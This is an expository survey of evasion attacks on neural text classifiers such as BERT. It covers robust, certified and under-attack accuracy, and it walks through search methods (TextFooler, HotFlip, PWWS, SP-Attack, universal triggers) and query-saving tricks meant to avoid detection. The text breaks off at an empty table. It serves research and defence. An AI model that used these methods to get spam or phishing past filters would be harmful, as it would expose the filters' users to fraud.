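# Evasion attacks on neural text classifiers and what defences cost on clean inputs

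## Clean queries, adversarial queries and how accuracy on each is measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one category from a fixed list. For example, a spam filter sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail, and a sentiment classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Many modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from examples that people have labelled. Their accuracy on ordinary text is above 90% on several standard tests, but it is much lower when someone has reworded the text to fool them.

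An evasion attack alters a text so that the classifier mislabels it, although the text's true label stays the same. The altered text is an adversarial query, and an input that nobody has tampered with in this way is a clean query. Judging a defence requires accuracy figures for both kinds of query, and those for adversarial queries are much harder to obtain.

### From text to label

In a neural classifier, a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then looks up a stored vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each token, and further layers combine these vectors. One of the simpler models in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) averages the word vectors of a film review and passes the average through two more layers. In larger models such as BERT, a language model that Google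 researchers released in 2018, the vector for each token depends on all the other tokens in the text.

The last layer produces one number per category, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $s_1, \dots, s_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

If a message gets a logit of 2 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. The classifier outputs the label with the highest probability. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the label would be the same without it. But some services return the probabilities along with the label, and these are useful to an attacker.

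Training adjusts the network's parameters until the network assigns high probabilities to the correct labels of the training texts. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on 4,459 text messages from a public spam collection. After one pass through these messages, the model correctly labelled 551 of 558 unseen messages (98.75%).

This procedure does not guarantee that two texts with the same meaning get the same label. Replacing a word with a synonym changes the input vector, which shifts the logits slightly and sometimes gives the wrong label the highest logit. Jia and colleagues describe a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than", which their normally trained network correctly labelled negative. When they replaced "found" with "discovered", the network labelled the review positive.

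### What the attacker knows and may change

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the query to an already trained model and leaves the model itself unchanged. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates evasion from poisoning, where the attacker interferes with the training, usually by planting or altering training examples. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, for example, used poisoning to make the SpamBayes spam filter useless while controlling only 1% of its training messages.

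Much of the early work on evasion concerned spam. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described spammers who inserted innocent words and broke up suspicious ones with punctuation, and modelled the contest as a game between classifier and adversary. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, then measured how many words a spammer needed to add. Up to 150 words got half of the blocked spam through when the spammer had to guess which words would help, and 30 were enough when the spammer could send test messages first.

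Feedback helps an attacker a great deal, and threat models (statements of what an attacker knows and can do) differ mainly in how much of it the attacker gets. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how the model's error on a text would change with each number in each embedding. A black-box attacker can only submit texts and read the model's outputs. If the outputs include scores, the attacker can tell when replacing a word has moved the text closer to the wrong label, even if the label has not changed yet. If the outputs are only labels, the attacker learns nothing from most single-word changes. An attacker who cannot query the target at all can still train a substitute model, attack that, and hope the target misclassifies the same texts.

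Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical. White-box attacks are still useful to defenders for testing a classifier against a worst-case adversary.

Researchers also give a black-box attacker a query budget, the number of texts the attacker may submit while searching. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, a comparison of eleven defences, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) allowed 50 queries per word of the text, or about 2,200 for a 44-word news item. The attacker rarely needs nearly that many against an undefended BERT. TextFooler, a score-based attack that replaces words with near-synonyms, used 317 queries on average.

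The permitted changes include misspelling or replacing words, paraphrasing a sentence and appending harmless text. Hummel and colleagues tried mild versions of several of these on their spam filter. They turned "network customer" into "netw0rk cust0mer", added stray spaces and appended "Thanks for your time." No spam message got through. This is weak evidence of robustness, because they chose the edits in advance, whereas a real attacker would use the filter's outputs to find better ones.

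Any set of rules for the attacker defines a perturbation set $B(x)$, which contains every version of the text $x$ that the attacker may submit. If each word of a 20-word message has five permitted forms, counting the original, $B(x)$ holds $5^{20}$ texts, or nearly $10^{14}$. For the film reviews that Jia and colleagues used, the median size was $10^{31}$. Nobody can test every text in sets this large, which is the main reason robustness is hard to measure.

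### Five measures

Take $n$ test texts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with true labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Write $f(x)$ for the classifier's label, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Clean accuracy is the plain share of correct answers:

$$\text{clean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

Papers on poisoning also use this measure. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) uses the same formula and abbreviates the measure as CACC.

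Robust accuracy asks for more. A text counts only if the classifier labels every member of $B(x)$ correctly, so the worst member decides:

$$\text{robust} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{x' \in B(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y_i]$$

One failure among the $10^{31}$ versions makes the minimum zero. This is the quantity a defender would like to know, and usually nobody can compute it. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, who state both formulas for a defence against typos, describe the two usual substitutes. One is to run an actual attack $a$, which turns each text into a single altered version $a(x)$ from $B(x)$, and to count the correct answers that remain:

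$$\text{under attack} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(a(x_i)) = y_i]$$

The other is certified accuracy, the share of texts for which somebody has proved that no member of $B(x)$ gets a wrong label. With $c(x_i) = 1$ when such a proof exists and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{certified} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(x_i)$$

The two substitutes bracket the true value:

$$\text{certified} \le \text{robust} \le \text{under attack}$$

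The left half holds because a text with a valid proof is robust by definition, while a robust text may lack a proof because the proof methods are conservative. The right half holds because $a(x)$ is a member of $B(x)$, so a classifier that is correct on every member is correct on $a(x)$. The converse can fail because an attack can easily miss a member that the classifier gets wrong.

Robust accuracy also cannot exceed clean accuracy as long as $x$ itself belongs to $B(x)$. It normally does, because the attacker may leave the text unchanged. If the rules required a change, such as an appended sentence, a classifier could in principle do better on altered text than on clean text.

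The gap between the certified lower bound on robust accuracy and the upper bound from an attack depends on the model. On 1,000 film reviews, Jia and colleagues certified 74.2% for a network they had trained so that its robustness could be proved, and its accuracy under their attack was 75.0%, so its robust accuracy is known to within a percentage point. For the same design with ordinary training, the two figures were 0.1% and 7.9%. The attack result is more informative in this case because it shows that the network fails on at least 92% of the reviews under attack.

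Both halves of the inequality require the proof and the attack to use the same $B(x)$, but published numbers often don't meet this condition. *SAFER* (2020) reports a certified accuracy of 87.35% for BERT on film reviews and concludes that accuracy under attack must be at least that high. Li and colleagues tested the same defence on the same dataset, but gave the attacker and defender different synonym sets and combined the defence's repeated predictions in a different way. In their test, TextFooler reduced accuracy to 39.5%. The two results are compatible because the proof covers only substitutions from its own synonym list.

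The fifth measure takes the attacker's side. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct texts for which the attack finds a version with the wrong label:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{clean} - \text{under attack}}{\text{clean}}$$

This form assumes that texts the classifier got wrong before the attack also count as errors under attack. Attack software typically skips these texts because they are already misclassified.

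### A worked example

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 940 of 1,000 clean texts. After an attack, it still labels 190 of those 940 correctly, and a proof guarantees its robustness on 120 of the 190.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 940 / 1,000 | 94.0% |
| Accuracy under attack | 190 / 1,000 | 19.0% |
| Certified accuracy | 120 / 1,000 | 12.0% |
| Robust accuracy | between 120 and 190 of 1,000 | 12.0% to 19.0% |
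| Attack success rate, initially correct texts | 750 / 940 | 79.8% |
| Attack success rate, all texts | 750 / 1,000 | 75.0% |

Seventy texts have survived the attack without a proof. A stronger attack might break some of them, or a sharper proof might cover them.

The last two rows describe the same attack on the same classifier, and they differ by almost five points because of the denominator alone. Papers are not always clear about which one they use. Li and colleagues define the success rate over "all texts attempted", which could mean either. Their figures for BERT on news items are 94.5% clean, 19.1% under TextFooler and a success rate of 79.6%. Dividing by all texts would give about 75%, so they must have left out the texts that the model got wrong to begin with. (The formula above gives 79.8%; the small remainder is there because they measured clean accuracy on the whole test set and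 the attack on 1,000 texts from it.)

*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) reports "adversarial accuracy", which is 100 minus the success rate. In the example, this is 20.2% with the first denominator and 25.0% with the second, which counts as correct 60 texts that the classifier never labelled correctly. Both figures are higher than the 19.0% from a direct count.

The success rate is even more misleading for comparing defences, because it can fall when a defence only makes clean accuracy worse. Suppose a defence cuts the number of correct clean answers from 940 to 700 and leaves the number that survive the attack at 190. The success rate falls from 79.8% to 72.9%, even though the classifier gets 240 more clean inputs wrong and is no more accurate under attack. Reporting clean accuracy alongside accuracy under attack makes this clear.

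### What the defender wants

A defender wants the classifier to answer more adversarial queries correctly without getting fewer clean ones right. In the example, that means more than 190 correct answers under attack and at least 940 on clean text. Li and colleagues set a slightly looser goal that allows a small drop in accuracy on clean data.

Even a small drop in clean accuracy can outweigh a large gain under attack, because most queries are probably clean. For example, a defence might raise accuracy under attack from 19% to 50% and lower clean accuracy from 94% to 92%. If one query in a hundred is adversarial, overall accuracy falls from about 93.3% to 91.6%. The defence raises overall accuracy only when adversarial queries make up more than about 6% of the traffic. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they often aren't. A phishing message that gets through may do far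 more harm than a newsletter in the wrong folder, in which case the defence is worth using at a lower share of adversarial queries.

### AG News and IMDB

This research often uses two public datasets, AG News and IMDB. AG News contains short news items, each with a title and a description, and the task is to classify each item as world, sports, business, or science and technology. It has 120,000 training items and 7,600 test items, averaging about 43 words each. IMDB contains film reviews labelled positive or negative, with 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. The reviews average a little over 200 words.

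In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, which introduced TextFooler, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) attacked BERT on 1,000 test texts each from AG News and IMDB. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 12.5% on AG News and from 90.9% to 13.6% on IMDB. Random guessing would score about 25% and 50%, respectively. An attacked classifier can do worse than chance because the attack keeps whichever wording produces a wrong answer.

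TextFooler changed an average of 22.0% of the words in a news item but only 6.1% in a review, because reviews are longer and offer many more places to look for a damaging substitution. Li and colleagues therefore let their attackers alter up to 30% of the words in an AG News item but only 10% in an IMDB review.

Choices like these affect the results considerably. For undefended BERT on IMDB under TextFooler's method, Jin and colleagues report 13.6% accuracy, Li and colleagues 10.3%, and *SAFER* 20.1%. These scores differ by nearly ten points, so a defended model's score means little without the undefended score from the same experiment.

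## How an attack searches for a misclassified rewording

Evading a text classifier is a search problem, because the perturbation set $B(x)$ is far too large to test in full and every test requires a query. TextFooler selected candidates well enough to cut BERT's accuracy on AG News to 12.5% while submitting only 357 versions of each news item on average.

### The four components of an attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) described 16 published attacks using the same four components. A goal function checks whether the attack has succeeded. The goal is usually any wrong label (an untargeted attack), but it can be one particular label. A transformation generates edits, for example by swapping two letters or replacing a word with a synonym. Constraints reject edits that change the text too much, such as a replacement with a different part of speech. A search method determines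 which of the remaining versions the attack submits to the classifier, and in what order.

The transformation and the constraints determine $B(x)$. A larger $B(x)$ usually contains more misclassified versions, which makes any search look better. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) objected that new search methods often came with a new set of permitted edits, so nobody could tell which had raised the success rate. In their tests against BERT on Yelp reviews, the same search succeeded on 33.7% of texts when the replacements came from word embeddings, and on 91.9% when they came from HowNet, a dictionary that breaks meanings into smaller units.

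### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler is an untargeted black-box attack that needs the classifier's scores. It begins by deleting each word in turn and recording how far the score of the true label falls. Write $F_y(x)$ for the score of the true label $y$, and $x_{\setminus i}$ for the text without its $i$-th word. The importance of that word is

$$I_i = F_y(x) - F_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

If deleting the word changes the predicted label to $z$, TextFooler also adds the rise in that label's score, $F_z(x_{\setminus i}) - F_z(x)$. It then sorts the words by importance and drops stop words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

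For the most important word, TextFooler finds up to 50 neighbours in a table of word embeddings, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Ordinary embeddings are a poor source of synonyms because they place words that occur in similar contexts close together. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) point out in *TextBugger* that "worst" and "better" can be near neighbours. Jin and colleagues therefore used embeddings that other researchers had adjusted for finding synonyms.

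TextFooler then uses a part-of-speech tagger to remove candidates of the wrong grammatical type. For each remaining candidate, it compares the sentence before and after the replacement using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into one vector, and drops the candidate if the similarity is below a threshold.

TextFooler queries the classifier with each surviving candidate. If any of them changes the label, it picks the one whose sentence is most similar to the original, and the attack ends. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the true label's score the most and moves to the next word in the ranking. This search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best option at each step and never revises an earlier choice.

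### A worked example

Take an invented review, "A warm and funny film with a gripping plot", and suppose that a classifier gives it a score of 0.96 for positive. All the scores here are invented too. Deleting the words one at a time gives the following:

| Deleted word | Score for positive | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| funny | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| gripping | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| warm | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| film | 0.95 | 0.01 |
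| a, and, with, a (each) | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| plot | 0.97 | −0.01 |

That took ten queries, one for the original and nine for the deletions. The attack starts with "funny". Suppose it has six neighbours in the embeddings: "comical", "humorous", "amusing", "hilarious", "comedy" and "strange". The tagger removes "comedy" because it is a noun, and the sentence comparison removes "strange". Testing the other four takes one query each. "Hilarious" scores 0.97, "amusing" 0.88, "humorous" 0.80 and "comical" 0.62. All four are still classified as positive, so the attack keeps "comical", which has the lowest score, and moves on to the next word.

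For "gripping", three candidates pass the filters. With "comical" already in place, "compelling" scores 0.66, "riveting" 0.47 and "thrilling" 0.38. The last two both turn the label negative. "Thrilling" lowers the score further, but TextFooler selects "riveting" if it leaves the sentence closer to the original. The result is then "A warm and comical film with a riveting plot". The attack changed two words and used 10 + 4 + 3 = 17 queries.

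Suppose "warm" and "film" also have three permitted replacements each, and "plot" has two. Since each word can also stay unchanged, $B(x)$ contains 5 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 960 versions, and the attack checked less than 2% of them.

### What the search costs

In general, a text has $L$ words with up to $K$ permitted replacements each. The greedy attack needs one query for the original, $L$ for the deletions and at most $K$ for each word it tries to replace:

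$$1 + L + KL = 1 + L(K+1)$$

When $K$ is large, this is roughly $K \times L$. An exhaustive search would have to try every combination:

$$(K+1)^L - 1$$

The greedy attack needs at most 101 queries for the 20-word message described earlier, which has four replacements per word and nearly $10^{14}$ versions. Doubling the message's length roughly doubles the number of queries but squares the number of versions.

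Jin and colleagues measured an average of 166 queries on 20-word film reviews and 1,134 on IMDB reviews of about 215 words. By the formula, an attack with 50 candidates per word could make almost 11,000 queries on an IMDB review. The measured average is about a tenth of that because the filters remove many candidates and the label usually flips long before the attack has tried every word.

This search needs few queries because it fixes the order of the words in advance. A more thorough greedy search tests every replacement of every word before each change, which takes on the order of $KL^2$ queries. Beam search does the same but keeps the best $b$ versions after each change instead of one, so it takes about $b$ times as many queries.

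Evolutionary methods keep a whole population of altered texts. In a genetic algorithm, each round changes a word here and there and combines replacements from two successful "parents" into a new text. Particle swarm optimisation also mixes each text with the best version it has reached so far and with the best in the population. Yoo and colleagues ran all of these against BERT on Yelp reviews, with the same permitted edits (synonyms from the dictionary WordNet) and no query limit:

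| Search method | Attack success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 53.9% | 118 |
| Ranking by gradient | 53.7% | 94 |
| Ranking by deletion, as in TextFooler | 54.3% | 238 |
| Ranking by saliency and best synonym (PWWS) | 58.2% | 395 |
| Greedy over all words | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Beam search, 8 versions | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 |

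Particle swarm search found a misclassified rewording for about 20 percentage points more of the texts than deletion ranking did, so a classifier that resists TextFooler may still fail under a more thorough search.

The ranking hardly helped in this test, because going through the words in random order worked about as well and took half the queries. With HowNet replacements, however, the attack succeeded on 91.9% of the reviews using the deletion ranking and only 72.3% using random order, so the benefit of ranking evidently depends on the set of edits.

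None of these searches can guarantee finding a misclassified version if one exists. To provide such a guarantee, Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, treated each edit as a step of a given length in a graph and used the A* path-finding algorithm to find the shortest path to a misclassified input. A* needs a lower bound on the remaining distance at each point. This bound is easy to compute for a linear classifier, but computing it for a deep network amounts to proving robustness, which is itself hard. They tested the method on Twitter bot detectors and on web traffic, where inputs are lists of features rather than prose.

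### Using gradients

A white-box attacker can estimate the effect of an edit without submitting it. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, did this for classifiers that read text character by character. Such a model represents each character as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position of that character and 0 everywhere else. Changing character $a$ to character $b$ moves the 1. If $J$ is the model's loss, the change in loss is approximately

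$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

where $x^{(a)}$ and $x^{(b)}$ are the entries for the two characters at that place in the text. One forward pass and one backward pass through the network supply these derivatives for every position and every character at once. A 200-character text over a 70-symbol alphabet has 13,800 possible single flips, and a black-box attacker would need a query for each.

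The estimate is rough because a gradient describes very small changes, and a flip is a large one. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after each flip and uses beam search to find flips that work well together. On AG News, it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the items, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only errors that the model made with at least 90% confidence. In one case, changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier label a world news item about Soweto as science and technology.

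HotFlip did much worse on whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to have an embedding close to the original word's and the same part of speech. Under these constraints, changing one or two words fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, or 2% of those it had labelled correctly.

Gradients can also replace the deletion step in a word-level attack, as they do in A2T, from *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021). This saves about one query per word, which matters because A2T has to generate fresh examples while a model is training. A2T is limited to 200 queries per text in training and 2,000 in evaluation.

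### Misspellings, weighted rankings and language models

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, an attack that ranks words by importance and misspells the top ones, for instance turning "heart" into "herat". A model with a fixed dictionary gives every word outside it the same "unknown" embedding, so one typo that a person barely notices can remove an important word from the model's input. Across eight datasets, the attack reduced accuracy by an average of 68% for a word-level recurrent network and 48% for a character-level convolutional network.

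TextBugger tries five small edits on each important word: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a lookalike character (as in "fo0lish") and replacing the word with a near neighbour. It keeps the edit that lowers the score the most. To save queries on long texts, it first submits each sentence on its own, discards those that the classifier labels differently from the whole document, and ranks words only in the remaining sentences. In 2018, Li, Ji and colleagues tested it on IMDB reviews against the sentiment services of Amazon and Microsoft, and it succeeded on every review they tried.

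TextFooler wastes queries on words that matter a great deal to the classifier but have no synonym that lowers the score. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduces PWWS, which ranks words with the synonyms taken into account. It multiplies a word's saliency, which is the score lost when the attacker blanks the word out, by the score lost with its best available synonym. But PWWS has to test all the synonyms before it can rank any word. Against BERT on Yelp reviews with HowNet replacements, it took 1,300 queries, compared with 364 for the deletion ranking, and raised the success rate from 91.9% to 95.1%.

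BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE use a language model such as BERT to generate replacements. They hide a word and use the model to fill the gap with words that suit the sentence. BAE can also insert new words, and CLARE can merge two neighbouring words into one. A word that fits the gap may still mean something different, so these attacks depend heavily on their similarity checks.

### Searching with labels alone, and triggers

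An attacker who sees only labels cannot rank words by their effect on the classifier's score, so label-only attacks usually start with a version so heavily altered that the classifier already gets it wrong. They then put original words back one at a time, keeping each restoration that leaves the label wrong. In the film review, the attacker might replace all five content words, then find that the label stays wrong when "warm", "film" and "plot" are restored. TextHoaxer and TextHacker, both from 2022, are label-only attacks.

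A universal trigger is a short string of words that changes the label of most texts when an attacker adds it to them. The attacker searches for it once, in advance, instead of running a new search for each text, and needs no queries afterwards. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) describes triggers that Wallace and colleagues found in 2019 using one model's gradients and that also worked on other models. Suffix attacks on large language models use a similar idea.

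### One word is often enough

*Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) reports that many successful existing attacks on BERT changed only one word. On MR, a set of short film reviews labelled positive or negative, this was true of 66% of CLARE's successes. The paper also introduces SP-Attack, which never changes more than one word. The table compares it with three older attacks. The success rates count a rewording only if its sentence similarity to the original is above 0.8.

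| Attack | AG News: success rate | AG News: successes with one word changed | MR: success rate | MR: successes with one word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 17.0% | 72.4% | 49.2% |
| BAE | 19.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 66.6% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% | 66.2% |
| SP-Attack | 82.7% | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |

SP-Attack is built on a property that Xu and colleagues call the flip capability of a word $w$. It is the share of correctly labelled training texts that the classifier gets wrong when $w$ replaces some word in them:

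$$\kappa(w) = \frac{\text{texts that } w \text{ can flip from at least one position}}{\text{texts labelled correctly}}$$

Xu and colleagues calculated $\kappa$ exactly for every word in BERT's vocabulary, which took 197 hours on a single graphics processor for AG News and 115 hours for MR. 95% of words could flip at least 6.5% of the texts in AG News and at least 12.4% in MR. The top 0.1% of words, about 30 of them, could flip as many as 38.7% of the texts in AG News and 49.4% in MR. These figures overstate the danger, because $\kappa$ also counts replacements that change the meaning of the sentence or turn it into nonsense.

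SP-Attack estimates $\kappa$ with gradients, much as HotFlip estimates the effect of a flip, and picks the 50 most powerful words. It tries them at different positions in the target text, collects versions that change the label, and outputs the one with the best combination of similarity and fluency. Computing the list this way requires access to the model, so an outsider could not do it. But Xu and colleagues point out that an insider could leak the list, and anybody who had it could then attack with queries alone.

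### Fewer queries, evolutionary search and Arabic

A service can spot an attacker by the many near-identical queries coming from one account. In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) reduced the number of queries by compiling two dictionaries of word substitutions beforehand, one for positive reviews (such as "brilliant" to "brainy") and one for negative reviews. For each of 200 frequent words in IMDB, they attacked 100 reviews containing the word with a modified TextFooler and recorded which substitutions flipped the label. They scored each substitution by how much it affected the classifier, how often it had worked and how much it changed the meaning. The attack applies the highest-scoring substitutions until the label changes, then undoes any that were not needed.

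On 1,000 IMDB reviews, the attack succeeded against BERT 99.70% of the time with an average of 27.49 queries. TextFooler succeeded 99.01% of the time but needed an average of 106.73. However, the 27.49 excludes the queries used to build the dictionary from the target model and to run 2,000 practice attacks afterwards. With a dictionary built on a similar model and no practice attacks, which is a fairer test for an attacker new to the target, the attack succeeded 97.73% of the time with an average of 31.22 queries. That is still very few, but the target was probably easy to fool because Enhos and colleagues had trained it on only 1,000 reviews.

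Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, returned to genetic algorithms. Their attack, GAversary, stores each altered text as a list of replacements. To mutate one, it picks a random word, finds candidates whose embeddings suit the few words on either side, and keeps the candidate that moves the score furthest towards the wrong label. They compared it with BAE and A2T on three kinds of classifier. These are the results for BERT:

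| | No attack | BAE | A2T | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MR | 84.2% | 36.5% | 59.8% | 19.5% |
| Words changed on MR | – | 13.7% | 12.0% | 20.7% |
| Queries on MR | – | 63 | 18 | 133 |
| Accuracy on AG News | 95.1% | 81.6% | 82.9% | 73.2% |

GAversary lowered accuracy the most, but this is weak evidence for evolutionary search because it had no part-of-speech or similarity constraint and so searched a larger $B(x)$ than its rivals. In one example it replaced "the" with "per". Yoo and colleagues had warned in 2020 against comparing search methods over different search spaces. BERT also stayed far more accurate on AG News under GAversary than it had under TextFooler in Jin and colleagues' test seven years earlier, although the two set-ups differ.

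Nearly all of this work is on English. Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, trained five BERT-type models to label Arabic tweets as positive or negative and ran six black-box attacks on them. Three of the attacks altered characters, two replaced words and one paraphrased the whole tweet. The word attacks started with the words that contributed most to the prediction, but the character attacks did not take importance into account.

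The most striking of them inserted diacritics, the small vowel marks that everyday written Arabic mostly leaves out. The accuracy of AraBERT, a model trained mainly on formal Arabic, fell from 94% to 2%. MARBERT, whose training included a wide range of dialects and messy tweets, still scored 94%. The tweets used to train all five models as classifiers had no diacritics. Replacing conjunctions with similar ones lowered AraBERT's accuracy by 58 points and MARBERT's by only 1.5.

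Paraphrasing reduced accuracy the most overall, by 76 points on average, including MARBERT's. It involved no search, since all five models received the same paraphrases. But a summarisation model wrote these paraphrases and changed most of each tweet, so the original label may no longer have been correct for some of them.

### Why small edits work

A classifier can reach high accuracy by relying on a few words that usually go with a label in ordinary text. Xu and colleagues found that putting the word "online" into business stories repeatedly made BERT label them as technology news. "Online" was presumably a good clue in the training data, but adding it to a story about a bank doesn't change the story's topic. When a classifier relies this heavily on a few words, an attacker can leave the rest of the text unchanged.

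The replacements also tend to be words that the model has seldom seen in training, so it has had little chance to learn what they imply. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020), Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues attacked RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT, and counted how often the original and replacement words occurred in the training set. On IMDB, a typical word that PWWS removed had occurred about 1,000 times, and a typical replacement about 80 times. In a sentence from another dataset, PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and the predicted label changed from positive to negative.

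But rarity alone does not make a synonym damaging. Mozes and colleagues also replaced random words with random synonyms, which were rarer still, at about 30 occurrences, and RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB fell only from 93.4% to 87.3%. When they still chose the words at random but used the classifier's scores to pick the most damaging synonym for each, accuracy fell to 41.5%, close to the 41.0% under PWWS. So most rare synonyms are harmless, and the attack works by using the scores to find the ones that aren't. Mozes and colleagues also limited replacements to words as common as the original. This weakened the attacks substantially, but it also left them with fewer candidates, so the test can't separate the two effects.

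Misspellings work for a related reason. A small change in spelling can greatly change a word's embedding. In the character-level model that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked, the nearest words to "pas!t" were "pasturing", "pasture" and "pastor", and "past" was not among the five nearest.

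## Whether the altered text still deserves its original label

When a rewording changes a classifier's answer, the new answer is an error only if the true label has stayed the same. TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a film review to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's label went from positive to negative. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives this as an example of an attack that changed the meaning. Most readers would probably call the new version negative too, which would make BERT's new label correct.

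A text's meaning and its correct label can change independently. Singh and colleagues show A2T changing "Wednesday" to "Thursday" in a news item about space tourism, which makes the item false but leaves its topic the same. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Attack software still checks for similar meaning, because no program has access to the true label of a newly generated text.

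### What the automatic checks miss

Most word-level attacks set a minimum similarity between the embeddings of the old and new words and between the original and altered sentences, require the new word to have the same part of speech, and cap the share of words changed.

The adjusted word embeddings that TextFooler uses largely separate antonyms, which ordinary embeddings place close together. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured how well similarity in these adjusted embeddings distinguishes true synonyms from other replacements, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.980 against antonyms, but only 0.627 against synonyms of the word in another sense. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" is a fair replacement and "urge" is not, though a dictionary lists both under "recommend". Against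 other forms of the same word, such as a verb with a different ending, the score was 0.433, worse than guessing.

True synonyms are also rare among the candidates. Of a word's 30 nearest neighbours in these embeddings, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong one. PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet, so they should all be synonyms in some sense of the word, but only 20.2% of the 26,600 swaps that Chiang and Lee examined fitted the sense of the original. The test relies on a program's guesses about word senses. It is also strict, because a word that WordNet doesn't list as a synonym may still leave a review just as positive.

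Sentence encoders are less useful than their scores suggest, because two sentences that share most of their words get similar vectors whatever the remaining words are. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words of a news item with random common words, the similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or higher. Attacks often use a similarity threshold of about 0.85 or lower. Replacing words with antonyms gave scores about as high as replacing them with synonyms.

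Searching for adversarial text makes mistakes in the automatic check for label preservation a bigger problem. The search tries many candidates and keeps one that gets past both the classifier and the check, so it tends to select texts that the check wrongly accepts. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) examines this weakness directly by running attacks on such checks.

In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) describe a further fault in TextFooler's sentence check. It compares each new version with the previous version instead of the original, so the text can drift a long way in small steps. Removing the check raised the attack's success rate on AG News only from 85.0% to 88.8%, while comparing with the original at the same threshold cut the rate from 85.0% to 25.0%.

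The remaining checks are of little use for judging whether the meaning has changed. A part-of-speech check would let "baffling" replace "riveting" because both are adjectives. A cap on changed words doesn't help when one word can reverse a verdict. Some attacks also use LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, but it misses many errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 correct news items, it reported only 0.97 errors per item.

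### Asking people

Morris and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of original and altered texts and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten people judged each pair. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and an older genetic attack 2.70, both below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues proposed as a minimum. The wording of the question matters because people asked only whether two texts are "similar" tend to say yes when most of the words match.

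They then built a stricter TextFooler, known as TF-adj. It raises the minimum word similarity to 0.9 and the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98 (using a different encoder), and rejects edits in which LanguageTool finds new errors. Morris and colleagues chose both thresholds from human ratings. These are the results against BERT:

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
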